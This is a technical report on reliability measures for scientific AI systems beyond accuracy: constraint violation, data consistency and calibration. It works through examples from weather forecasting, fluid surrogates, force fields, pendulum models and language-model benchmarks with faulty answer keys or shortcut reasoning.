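# Reliability measures beyond accuracy for AI systems in science: constraint violation, consistency with data, and calibration

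## What is being measured, and on which systems

Scientists use AI systems to predict airflow around wings, forecast the weather, work out the shapes of proteins, turn scanner readings into images and answer questions about research. The usual test compares a system's outputs with known answers and averages how often they are right or how close they come. Three other measures of reliability are constraint violation, data consistency and calibration. Constraint violation measures whether the output breaks known laws, such as the conservation of energy. Data consistency measures whether the output fits the data that came with the task. Calibration measures whether the system's stated confidence matches its record, so that claims made at 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time.

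A good accuracy score usually doesn't settle whether a model obeys constraints, is consistent with data, and is well calibrated. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (Cook, 2026) points out that an accurate model seldom respects conservation laws automatically, because quite different processes, with different conservation properties, can generate the same data. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) reports many learned climate models that do well on conditions like those in their training data but fail to conserve energy under a forcing, meaning an outside influence on the climate.

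### The systems

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a slower physical simulation. To compute the flow of air around a wing section, for example, a conventional solver divides the space around the wing into small cells and repeatedly adjusts the speeds and pressures in them until the equations of flow nearly balance. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) write in *NeuroForge* that this takes minutes to hours for each new shape, while a surrogate takes milliseconds. The speedup matters most when the same calculation must be repeated many times. Cook describes nuclear models in which one run can take hours or days, and fitting the free parameters takes hundreds of thousands to millions of runs.

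Weather models do something similar for the whole atmosphere. AIFS, the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as input produces a longer forecast, called a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that it runs in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. ECMWF put a second version into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Its single-forecast configuration has a more realistic pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics, but *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) notes that such gains did not translate directly into better verification scores.

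A structure predictor takes a protein's chemical sequence and outputs the positions of the protein's atoms. ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub (2026) released in May 2026, does this for single proteins and for complexes of several molecules. No two atoms in a correct structure can occupy the same place.

Reconstruction methods work backwards from measurements to the object that produced them. A CT scanner, for example, records how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body along many lines, and the method turns those readings into a picture of the tissue.

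Language models take in text and produce text. If someone pastes in a table of melting points and asks which compound melts first, the answer should agree with the table. A balanced chemical equation written by the model should have the same atoms on both sides. A language model may also answer the same question differently when asked twice. Run-to-run consistency is how often repeated runs agree. It differs from data consistency because a model can give the same answer every time and still contradict the table.

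### Accuracy scores, residuals and reference data

Suppose the true temperatures on three days are 10, 12 and 15 degrees, and a model forecasts 11, 12 and 13. If a forecast within one degree counts as right, two of the three are right and the percent correct is 67%. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) uses the size of the misses. The errors are 1, 0 and −2, their squares are 1, 0 and 4, the mean of the squares is 1.67, and its square root is 1.29 degrees. In general, for n errors e₁ to eₙ,

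RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n).

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging. Errors of 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as errors of 0, 0 and 3, but the RMSE is 1 for the first set and 1.73 for the second. This report calls any such average an "accuracy score", whether it counts right answers or measures distances from them.

A residual is the amount by which an output misses a condition. Computing it requires only the output and the condition, whereas computing an error, which is the distance from the right answer, requires knowing that answer. Cook gives the standard form for linear equations. If the task is to find x such that Ax = b, and the model proposes x̃, the residual is b − Ax̃. For the equation 2x = 6 and the proposal 2.9, the residual is 6 − 5.8 = 0.2, which can be computed without knowing that x is 3.

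The condition can also be a measurement. A forward model calculates the measurements a given object would produce. For example, a scan might cover a square object made of four cells, with densities 1 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. Beams pass along each row and down each column, and the forward model adds up the densities along each beam, which gives 1 every time. If a reconstruction puts 1 and 0.5 in the top row, the forward model predicts 1.5 for that row's beam, but the scanner recorded 1, so the residual is 0.5. Data consistency means that the residuals are no larger than the noise in the measurements.

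Accuracy scores need reference data, meaning the simulation, experiment or historical record that the tester treats as the truth, and those data have errors of their own. Many learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis (a record of past weather that combines observations with simulation). Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) note in *PhysMetrics.Weather* that ERA5's water budget does not quite close, because merging in observations disturbs it. A forecast could therefore match ERA5 perfectly and still gain or lose water.

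Surrogates have the same problem with the solvers that generate their training data. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, discusses gases so thin that the ordinary equations of flow stop working. The standard solver for these gases relies on random sampling, so its output is noisy. Roohi writes that a surrogate of that solver "cannot be more right than its teacher", and therefore separates three levels of evidence: the surrogate matches the solver, the solver matches experiment, and the surrogate matches experiment. Most studies in the field show that the surrogate matches the solver, but far fewer test it against experiment. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) points out that experimental data, like simulations, don't capture physical reality exactly, and that a mismatch between the data and the equations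 limits how accurate a network trained on both can become.

### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint is a condition that every correct answer must meet. Constraints differ in strength, and a tester who confuses their strengths will report violations that aren't there.

Some quantities must not change at all. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, use the energy of a frictionless pendulum. For unit mass and length it is

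H = ½ω² − g cos θ,

where θ is the angle from straight down, ω is the speed at which the angle changes, and g is 9.81. Let go of the pendulum at rest at 60 degrees and H is −4.905. At the bottom of the swing cos θ is 1, so ω has to be 3.13 for H to keep its value. If a surrogate gives 3.00, H comes out at −5.31 and the residual is about −0.41, energy that has vanished with no friction to take it. Bukowski and colleagues first measured the drift in their own reference trajectories, found it to be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, and could therefore put any larger drift down to the learned models. The atmosphere has an invariant too: over the length of a weather forecast, the total mass of dry air stays the same.

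Unlike the mass of dry air, the mass of water in the atmosphere changes. Evaporation adds water and rain and snow remove it, so the constraint is a budget in which the change in stored water must equal what came in minus what went out. If, over one day, a global average of 2.9 mm evaporates and 2.7 mm falls, stored water should rise by 0.2 mm. A forecast in which it rises by 0.5 mm has a residual of 0.3 mm, and one in which it stays constant, as dry air should, has a residual of −0.2 mm. Checking the budget requires every source and sink, which the outputs may not include. The forecast variables that Kasteleyn and colleagues could compare across models include neither evaporation nor rainfall. They instead compare the trend in total water with the trend in ERA5 over the same days, so the check again depends on the reference data and their errors.

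Some constraints are inequalities. Densities and rainfall cannot be negative, and convective rain, the part of the total that comes from rising warm air, cannot exceed the total. Moldovan and colleagues found that the earlier, pre-operational AIFS frequently broke both rules. The residual of an inequality is the amount by which the output violates it, or zero if the output satisfies it. A forecast of −0.2 mm of rain, for example, has a residual of 0.2 mm. Inequalities are easy to satisfy, since a forecast of 5 mm has a residual of zero whether the day turns out wet or dry.

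Constraint satisfaction is also easy to build in. The revised AIFS has a final step that turns negative rainfall into zero and computes convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. These are hard constraints, which the design forces every output to meet. A soft constraint is a penalty during training that discourages violations. According to Roohi, such a penalty lowers the average violation on cases like the training data but guarantees nothing for any single output or for unfamiliar cases.

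Some textbook physics relations don't belong in these categories because they hold only approximately. Away from the equator, for example, the effect of the Earth's rotation roughly balances the pressure differences that drive large-scale winds, but real storms depart from that balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore look for forecasts with about as much imbalance as the reference data, and would count a forecast with none as unrealistic.

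### Testing without the right answer

Software testers call the lack of a reliable way to judge an output the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains it with a program that identifies leap years. The right answers for that program are easy to find, but for most real programs they are unknown in advance and take a lot of work to determine. Surrogates are hard to check because they are built to replace calculations that take too much computation to repeat. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the usual test, error on cases kept out of training, "necessary but incomplete" in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*.

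Science has more ways than most fields to check a prediction without knowing the right answer, partly because it has physical laws to test predictions against. For example, Jabbary and Ghanavati put a predicted airflow into the equations of flow and compute the residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy them, with no reference solution. Symmetry provides another check. In a symmetrical channel, turning the input upside down should also turn the predicted flow upside down. This is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester may not know the right output for an input but knows how the output should change when the input changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts that T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998.

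Passing these checks is necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing systems that learn by trial and error, explains that if a correct program must satisfy a metamorphic relation, then violating the relation proves a program incorrect. Satisfying it does not prove the program correct. For example, every leap year is divisible by 4, so a program that lists 1902 as a leap year is wrong. A program that lists 1900 passes this check but is also wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

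A simulated pendulum that hangs motionless at 60 degrees forever conserves its energy exactly, although a real one would swing. In the four-cell scan, swapping the two diagonals gives a different object for which the forward model predicts the same four readings. Roohi reports the same ambiguity in shock waves in thin gases, where materially different populations of fast molecules fit the same measured profiles of the bulk gas within realistic noise.

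A prediction can have a small residual and a large error. Take the equations x = 1 and 0.001y = 0.001, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1. The guess x = 1, y = 11 misses the second equation by only 0.01 but misses y by 10. Jabbary and Ghanavati found a version of this problem in airflow, where some errors do not affect their residual at all. In one experiment, successive rounds of correction reduced the mean squared error of one velocity component from 3.92 to 2.29 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. Their residual is still useful as a warning. Given one prediction from the worst tenth and one from the rest, the worse one had the larger residual about nine times in ten.

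A failed check counts against the system only if the law applies to the case and the tester can measure the violation precisely enough. Li and colleagues require both before they admit a check. For air moving fast enough to compress, they excluded the rule that equal volumes must flow into and out of a region, because a correct flow would break it. They also require the tolerance to exceed the numerical error of the measuring calculation. Jabbary and Ghanavati's reference solutions have nonzero residuals because the grid used to compute them is too coarse, so requiring exactly zero would have rejected correct solutions.

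Unlike the other two measures, calibration needs many known outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them, and someone has to record which days were wet. For a system that states a range instead of a probability, the equivalent is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. Here, too, a system can pass without skill. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every day is calibrated. This constant forecast is a trivial baseline, a predictor with no skill that a tester runs to see which measures it passes. It fails on discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates wet days from dry ones.

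## Find out what the accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on cell 4 in a row of ten map cells and none on the others. One forecast puts the same storm in cell 5. It is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, so its mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) is (100 + 100)/10 = 20. A forecast of no rain is wrong by 10 mm in only one cell, so its MSE is 100/10 = 10. A third forecast puts 5 mm in each of cells 4 and 5, and its MSE is (25 + 25)/10 = 5. The third forecast has the best score, even though it predicts half the peak rainfall over twice the area.

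A misplaced storm counts as an error twice, once where it fell and once where the forecast put it, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Skok and Pic (2026) point out in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* that a forecast therefore scores better if it leaves an event out than if it places it slightly wrong. Cell-by-cell scores are also poor at distinguishing near misses from bad ones, since a storm in cell 10 gets the same score of 20 as a storm in cell 5.

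| Forecast | MSE | Total rain (truth: 10) | Peak (truth: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell away | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Storm six cells away | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No storm | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 mm in each of two cells | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A conservation check on the total detects only the missing storm. The smeared storm has the correct total, so only its peak or its spectrum reveals the error. A spectrum splits a field into waves of different lengths and records the strength of each. If the ten cells form a ring, so that whole waves fit, moving the storm does not change the spectrum. Smearing the storm weakens the ten-cell wave by 5% and removes the two-cell wave (up in one cell, down in the next).

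### Why blurring lowers the error

The smear is a sensible hedge for a forecaster who cares only about MSE. If the storm is equally likely to hit cell 4 or cell 5, picking one cell gives an MSE of 0 when it's right and 20 when it's wrong, for an average of 10. The smear has an MSE of 5 either way.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out the general case. Take a quantity that varies around zero with standard deviation 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. Then

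expected MSE = σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic swings (σ = 1) gets 0.80, and one with swings only 60% as large gets 0.64. Below a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic swings does worse than forecasting the average every day. A model that trains on MSE therefore learns to damp whatever it can't predict well. When Subich and colleagues retrained the weather model GraphCast with a formula that scores strength and placement separately, its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

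MSE penalizes misplacement most heavily for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude A. If the forecast puts a wave of length λ a distance d from its true position, the MSE is A²[1 − cos(2πd/λ)]. A displacement of 50 km gives an MSE of 0.05A² for a 1,000 km wave and A² for a 200 km wave. Leaving the wave out gives an MSE of A²/2 in both cases, so omission scores better once the displacement exceeds a sixth of the wavelength.

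Blurring is therefore a useful trivial baseline. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) reports a trained model that corrected a five-day forecast of atmospheric moisture for Storm Darcy, in February 2021, and cut its RMSE by 0.28 kg/m². Blurring the original forecast cut it by 0.1 kg/m², about a third as much, without any training. This comparison covers only one forecast on one day.

### Lower velocity error, worse fluctuations

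Fluctuations over time raise the same problem. Suppose the speed of a flow at some point is 1, 3, 1, 3 in successive frames. A constant forecast of 2 has an RMSE of 1. A forecast of 3, 1, 3, 1 has fluctuations of the right size but mistimes them, and its RMSE is 2. Fluctuation energy, which is half the mean squared departure from the time average, reverses the ranking, because it is 0.5 for both the truth and the mistimed forecast but 0 for the constant one.

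Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, computed both kinds of error for four surrogates of the flow around a wing section. All four were neural operators, networks that learn to turn one whole field into another, and each took 20 frames of measured velocities and predicted the next 20. One of them, called the "reference", served as the baseline for comparison. In the larger of two sets of test windows, a convolutional neural operator had a relative velocity error about 16% lower than the reference's (0.102 against 0.121), but its fluctuation-energy error was about 23% higher (0.657 against 0.534). The same reversal appeared in 18 of the 23 experimental runs.

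This pattern did not hold for all four. Another operator had an even lower velocity error, 0.083, and a fluctuation-energy error that the test couldn't distinguish from the reference's. A third was worse on both. A lower velocity error is therefore not enough to tell whether the fluctuations got better or worse, so they have to be measured too.

Fluctuation-energy error can be misleading too. It averages over windows, each scaled by its own energy, so it can improve while the total energy becomes less accurate. Chakraborty and Chen shrank the reference model's predicted fluctuations by 2.5% in one direction and 6.5% in the other. Both errors fell slightly, but the model had produced only about 82% of the measured fluctuation energy before the shrinking, and it produced about 76% afterward. They had picked the two percentages using the test data. When they picked them on some runs and tested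 on others, the improvement in fluctuation-energy error was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the energy deficit still grew.

These results come from a single benchmark with one wing section, and both sets of windows come from the same 23 runs. Chakraborty and Chen don't conclude that the reference is the better model for engineering use, because the two errors measure different things and the right one depends on the job.

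### Right answers by invalid routes

Tests of language models usually score only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, notes that such a score can't show whether the model reasoned about the physics or recalled a familiar problem.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to count the correct answers that models reach by invalid shortcuts such as guessing or searching. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The hard problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They used easy textbook problems as a control.

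They judged each solution by three questions. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Does it bypass the ability being tested, or is it a legitimate way of using it? Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions? Trying a candidate answer can pass or fail by these criteria. Asked to identify a thallium salt, one model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal, and stopped. It never computed the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so nothing in its solution ruled them out. A solution to a similar problem counted as clean because it first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

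Three models judged the solutions by majority vote. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model judged its own work. To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of them. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found, and it flagged 17% of the solutions the experts passed.

The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to the textbook problems, 28.3% to the competition problems and 37.4% to the HLE questions, including solutions with wrong final answers. Among answers that the accuracy score counted as correct, it flagged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Excluding the flagged answers can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Kimi-K3, at 48.1% to 46.9%, but 38.0% of its answers were both correct and free of shortcuts, compared with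 41.7% for Kimi-K3.

Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But whether the rates are lower bounds depends on how common shortcuts are. At its measured error rates, the panel would flag about 32 of 100 solutions if 35 contained shortcuts, and about 21 if only 10 did. The 2.2% rate on textbook problems suggests that false flags are rarer on easy material, but the low rates for some models on hard problems could still be too high.

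An answer reached by a shortcut can still be reliable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, searched nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. Someone who needs the primes can therefore use them, though the result gives little evidence of whether the model can do number theory.

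They also instructed three of the models to derive each answer rigorously or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest version of this instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the drop in accuracy came from answers that had used shortcuts.

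### Faulty answer keys

An accuracy score can also understate a model's ability. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, most of them at Yale, re-grade six physics benchmarks. From four of these, they took 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had originally been marked wrong on. The model had made an error on only 12 of them. On 143, the question or its answer key was faulty. On the other 95, the model and the key were both right, but the grader failed to recognise the model's answer. One grading program rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

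One faulty answer key gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2 for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and a constraint check on the key would have caught the error.

The reviewers' labels were not very consistent. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third person settled. But only 22 of the disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. Counting all 22 as model errors would bring the total to at most 34, still a small minority of the cases.

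The audit's effect on the scores needs careful interpretation. On these four benchmarks, the reviewers checked only answers marked wrong, so they would have missed a faulty answer key that happened to match a wrong answer. They also dropped the faulty questions, which raises a score almost automatically. On the physics part of HLE, they dropped 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had earned nothing on those 86, its original marks alone would give it about 82% on the remaining 116. A benchmark in condensed matter theory provides better evidence, because experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader before and after, the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

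Errors in the answer key distort every measure that uses it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, which is perfect calibration. Now suppose the key is wrong on a tenth of the questions the model got right and a tenth of those it got wrong, and that none of the model's wrong answers happen to match the key. The model scores 81 and looks overconfident by 9 points. Measured discrimination also gets worse, because some correct answers given with high confidence are counted as errors.

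More questions don't help. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) give the relation for any yes-or-no label. If a wrong answer gets credit with probability a, a right answer gets credit with probability b, and the true share of right answers is m, then

share marked right = a + (b − a)m.

In the example, a is 0, b is 0.9 and m is 0.9, which gives 0.81. A larger test only estimates the 0.81 more precisely, and a majority vote among several graders doesn't generally remove the bias. A tester who knows a and b can solve for m. Hanada and Futami estimate a and b from several graders' marks on the same questions. They assume that the graders err independently, which isn't true of graders who share an answer key. Adjusting the model's confidence to fit the faulty marks would lower a correct 90% to 81%.

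The effect is large in practice. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in HLE. On the corrected items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error, roughly the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 points. Models helped propose some of the corrections, which might favour answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

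Errors in measured reference data cause the same problem in numerical tests. If the model's errors are independent of the reference errors, the squares of their RMSEs add. Tested against thermometers with an RMSE of 0.4 degrees, a perfect model would get an RMSE of 0.4, and a model with a true RMSE of 0.3 would get √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

### List the failures, then choose the measures

Before choosing measures, a tester should write down the ways an output could be wrong without the accuracy score getting worse. A good way to find them is to damage outputs on purpose. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) describes this as a standard way of testing weather scores, in which the tester shifts, deforms, blurs or biases a forecast by a known amount and sees how the score changes. For forecasts that give probabilities, Skok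 and Pic offer 31 artificial cases in which the tester knows every error in advance.

1. Take a sample of the system's own outputs and damage copies of them, one kind of damage at a time. Perfect outputs won't do for this, because blurring a perfect forecast always raises its error, while blurring an imperfect one may lower it.
2. Recompute the accuracy score. Write down each kind of damage that leaves it unchanged, improves it or barely moves it. Put first the failures that would change a decision someone makes from the output.
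3. Choose a measure for each, and run it on the damaged copies to confirm that it responds.
4. Run the same measure on a trivial baseline, such as a forecast of no storm, to see what it lets through.
5. Check a random sample of the answer key, including questions that the system got right.

A first list might look like this:

| Failure | Effect on the accuracy score | Measure that responds |
|---|---|---|
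| Blurred storm | Often improves | Peak, or spectrum |
| Fluctuations too weak | Often improves | Total fluctuation energy, predicted over measured |
| Slow gain or loss of water | Barely moves | Residual of the water budget |
| Two overlapping atoms in a large protein | Barely moves | Count of overlaps |
| Image that contradicts the scanner readings | May not move | Residual between predicted and recorded readings |
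| Right answer by an invalid route | None | Expert review of the derivation |
| 99% confidence in every answer | None | Calibration and discrimination |

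## Measure how far a prediction breaks a physical law

A slow gain or loss of energy barely moves an accuracy score, because each step of a rollout adds only a little error. It becomes visible when a tester computes the energy itself at every step. The procedure works for any quantity that should stay constant:

1. Write the quantity as a function of the state, meaning the variables that the model predicts. For the pendulum, the state is the angle θ and its rate of change ω, and the energy is H = ½ω² − g cos θ.
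2. Compute it at every step of the rollout.
3. Report the drift (the slope of the best-fitting straight line over time), the spread (the standard deviation) and the worst case (the largest departure from the starting value).
4. Divide each figure by a scale, and name the scale.
5. Repeat all this on the reference data and on a trivial baseline.

The table shows why one figure isn't enough. The true energy is 10 throughout, and each rollout gives one value per second.

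| Energy along the rollout | Drift per second | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 10.0, 10.3, 10.0, 10.3, 10.0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 10.0, 10.0, 10.4, 10.0, 10.0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The spreads are nearly equal, but only the first rollout is steadily gaining energy. If it keeps gaining at this rate, its energy will double in 100 seconds, while the other two will still be near 10.

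The formula in step 1 should come from physics. Bukowski and colleagues instead tried to learn it by training a network to output a number that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. For the pendulum, this number had almost no correlation with the energy (R² = 0.0006, where 1 is a perfect match). R² rose to 0.997 only when they also trained the network on the true energy at the start of each trajectory.

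### The pendulum on two scales

In their main experiment, Bukowski and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates each small change of state by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The model predicted 200 steps of 0.005 seconds, or one second in all, about half of a full swing back and forth. After each step, the researchers nudged the state towards its starting energy, as estimated by a second network.

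The rollouts were accurate, with a mean squared error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. But the energy spread within a rollout was 0.023, compared with 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the true data. The paper reports the rollout spread as 36,000 times larger.

Another possible scale is the range of energies in the test set. The pendulums started at up to 90 degrees on either side, with ω between −3 and 3. Their possible energies run from −9.81, for a pendulum hanging at rest, to 4.5, for a horizontal one with ω at 3 or −3. A spread of 0.023 is about 0.2% of that range of about 14.3.

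Both figures are correct. The 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ is numerical error in the reference solver, so the ratio of 36,000 confirms that the violation comes from the model. But the ratio is a poor measure of how bad the violation is, because a solver with 100 times more numerical error would have cut it to about 360 without any change to the model. The ratio is also not much use for comparing systems. For a projectile, the same kind of model had an energy spread of 0.11, nearly five times the pendulum's, but a ratio of only 7,500.

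The percentage is better for judging whether the violation matters. At 0.2% of the range, the model can still easily distinguish a gentle swing from a vigorous one. But the percentage depends on the test set. A set with only gentle swings would have a smaller range, so the same violation would be a larger percentage of it.

Neither figure measures what happens after the first second. If the spread of 0.023 comes from a steady drift, the energy changes by √12 × 0.023 = 0.08 per second, because the standard deviation of evenly spaced values along a line is about 1/√12 of their total change. Over a minute, it would change by 4.8, a third of the range. If the energy only fluctuates around a constant, the violation will stay near 0.2%. Bukowski and colleagues give only the spread and suggest plotting energy over time as future work. They trained each model only once, for a course project, so the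 exact numbers could change with another run.

Over one second, the large energy error is also roughly what one would expect from the small prediction error. The square root of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.018. If that is the typical error in ω, then at ω = 1.5 it changes H by about 1.5 × 0.018 = 0.027, which is close to the measured spread. The energy check is more informative on long rollouts, where small errors can accumulate.

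A conservation score should be reported with an accuracy score, because a prediction can conserve energy and still be wrong. The trivial baseline, which predicts that the pendulum stays frozen at its release angle, conserves energy better than every model in the study. After one second, a real pendulum released at 60 degrees is almost at 60 degrees on the other side, so this prediction is wrong by nearly 120 degrees. A rollout that passes through all the right states at half the right speed also conserves energy perfectly. A tester can detect that error by checking that θ changes at the rate ω, but the frozen pendulum passes this check because its angle is constant and its ω is zero.

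### Scales that mislead and scales that don't

A common choice is to divide by the starting energy. Lahouari, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *MolCryst-MLIPs*, do this for simulations of nine molecular crystals. If E₀ is the starting energy and Eₖ is the energy at step k, their figure is the average over all steps of

|Eₖ − E₀| / |E₀|.

They report values around 10⁻⁷ for all nine. The physical size of the departure depends on E₀. If E₀ is 10,000 electronvolts (eV), the average departure is 0.001 eV, and if E₀ is 10 eV, it is a thousand times smaller.

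Measuring a violation relative to the starting energy is unreliable because the zero of energy is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every pendulum energy doesn't change the motion, but it makes any relative violation smaller. With the formula for H above, a pendulum released at rest from 90 degrees has a starting energy of zero, so even a tiny violation is infinite relative to it. Differences between energies don't depend on where zero is set, so the range of energies in the test set is a safer scale. For moving atoms, a good choice is the average kinetic energy per atom, about 39 thousandths of an electronvolt (39 meV) at room temperature.

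Sometimes the physics supplies the scale. When light hits a grating, a surface with fine regular grooves, it leaves in several beams. If the material absorbs nothing, the power of these beams must add up to the power that came in, so the natural scale is the incoming power. Prehn and Jung (2026), in *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures*, trained surrogates for such gratings. For each beam m, the surrogate predicts a 2 × 2 matrix Jₘ that converts the incoming light wave into the outgoing one. Their measure of violation is

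Δ = the largest entry, in absolute value, of Σ Jₘ†Jₘ − I,

where † means the conjugate transpose and I is the identity matrix. Δ is zero only if the power balances for every polarisation of the incoming light (the direction in which its electric field oscillates).

They compared an ordinary network with one whose last step forces the output to obey this law. Both had mean squared errors of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ on test cases, with the constrained network slightly better. But Δ was about 10⁻² for the ordinary network and 10⁻⁶ for the constrained one.

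Part of the gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² comes from comparing a squared error with an unsquared one. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a typical error of 0.003 in the amplitude of the light. Power is the square of amplitude, so if the light splits into two equal beams, each has half the power and an amplitude of 0.707. If the surrogate makes a typical error and predicts 0.710 for both, the total power comes to 1.008, almost 1% more than went in.

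An extra 1% of light can still cause large errors if it compounds. Prehn and Jung used their surrogate to design a display for augmented-reality glasses, in which light meets one grating after another. If the surrogate added 1% at each encounter, a hundred encounters would multiply the predicted light by 2.7. They also warn that a program searching for the best design may favour designs whose predictions violate energy conservation. For example, a search for the brightest display could select gratings for which the surrogate predicts more light leaving than arriving.

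### Two ways to predict forces

Drift matters a great deal in molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. A program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats this thousands to millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces are slow, so many researchers replace them with a machine-learned force field, a neural network trained on their results.

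The network can predict the energy E of the whole arrangement of atoms, and the program then computes the forces as

F = −∇E,

which means that the force on each atom points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Or the network can output the forces directly. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) puts the cost of computing forces from the energy at two to three times that of predicting them directly, and notes that direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks.

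Forces derived from an energy are conservative, which means they do no net work when the atoms return to where they started. Forces that a network predicts directly may break this rule. Suppose the true force on a particle is zero, but the network predicts a force of 0.01 that always points anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1. Each anticlockwise trip around the circle adds 2π × 0.01 = 0.063 to the particle's energy, and a hundred trips add 6.3. Another network also predicts a force of 0.01, but always pointing east. This force adds energy when the particle moves east and removes the same amount when it moves back west. Both networks have the same average force error, but only the first violates conservation of energy.

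*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) gives a test for whether forces are conservative at a single arrangement of atoms. The rate at which force component a changes with coordinate b must equal the rate at which force component b changes with coordinate a. If the anticlockwise force is Fₓ = −0.01y and F_y = 0.01x, the two rates are −0.01 and 0.01, so it fails. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, which give 4,005 pairs to compare, so the full test takes a lot of computation. The review also notes that direct prediction can be conservative if a designer builds the condition into the network.

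### Testing a force field for drift

The usual test is a constant-energy run, in which the simulated atoms exchange no energy with their surroundings. Many practical simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to hold the temperature steady. The tester has to switch it off because it can hide energy drift. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) notes that thermostats can correct small violations but make the simulation less efficient at exploring the possible arrangements of the atoms.

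Even a perfectly conservative force field won't give a perfectly constant energy, because the program moves the atoms in finite steps. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, cite a bound for the standard stepping method. For a step of length Δt and a run of length T,

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ C Δt² + C_N Δtᴺ T.

Here E is the total energy, C and C_N are constants, and N is larger when the predicted energy is smoother. The first term is a wobble that doesn't grow with time. The second is a drift, which stays small if the predicted energy varies smoothly as the atoms move.

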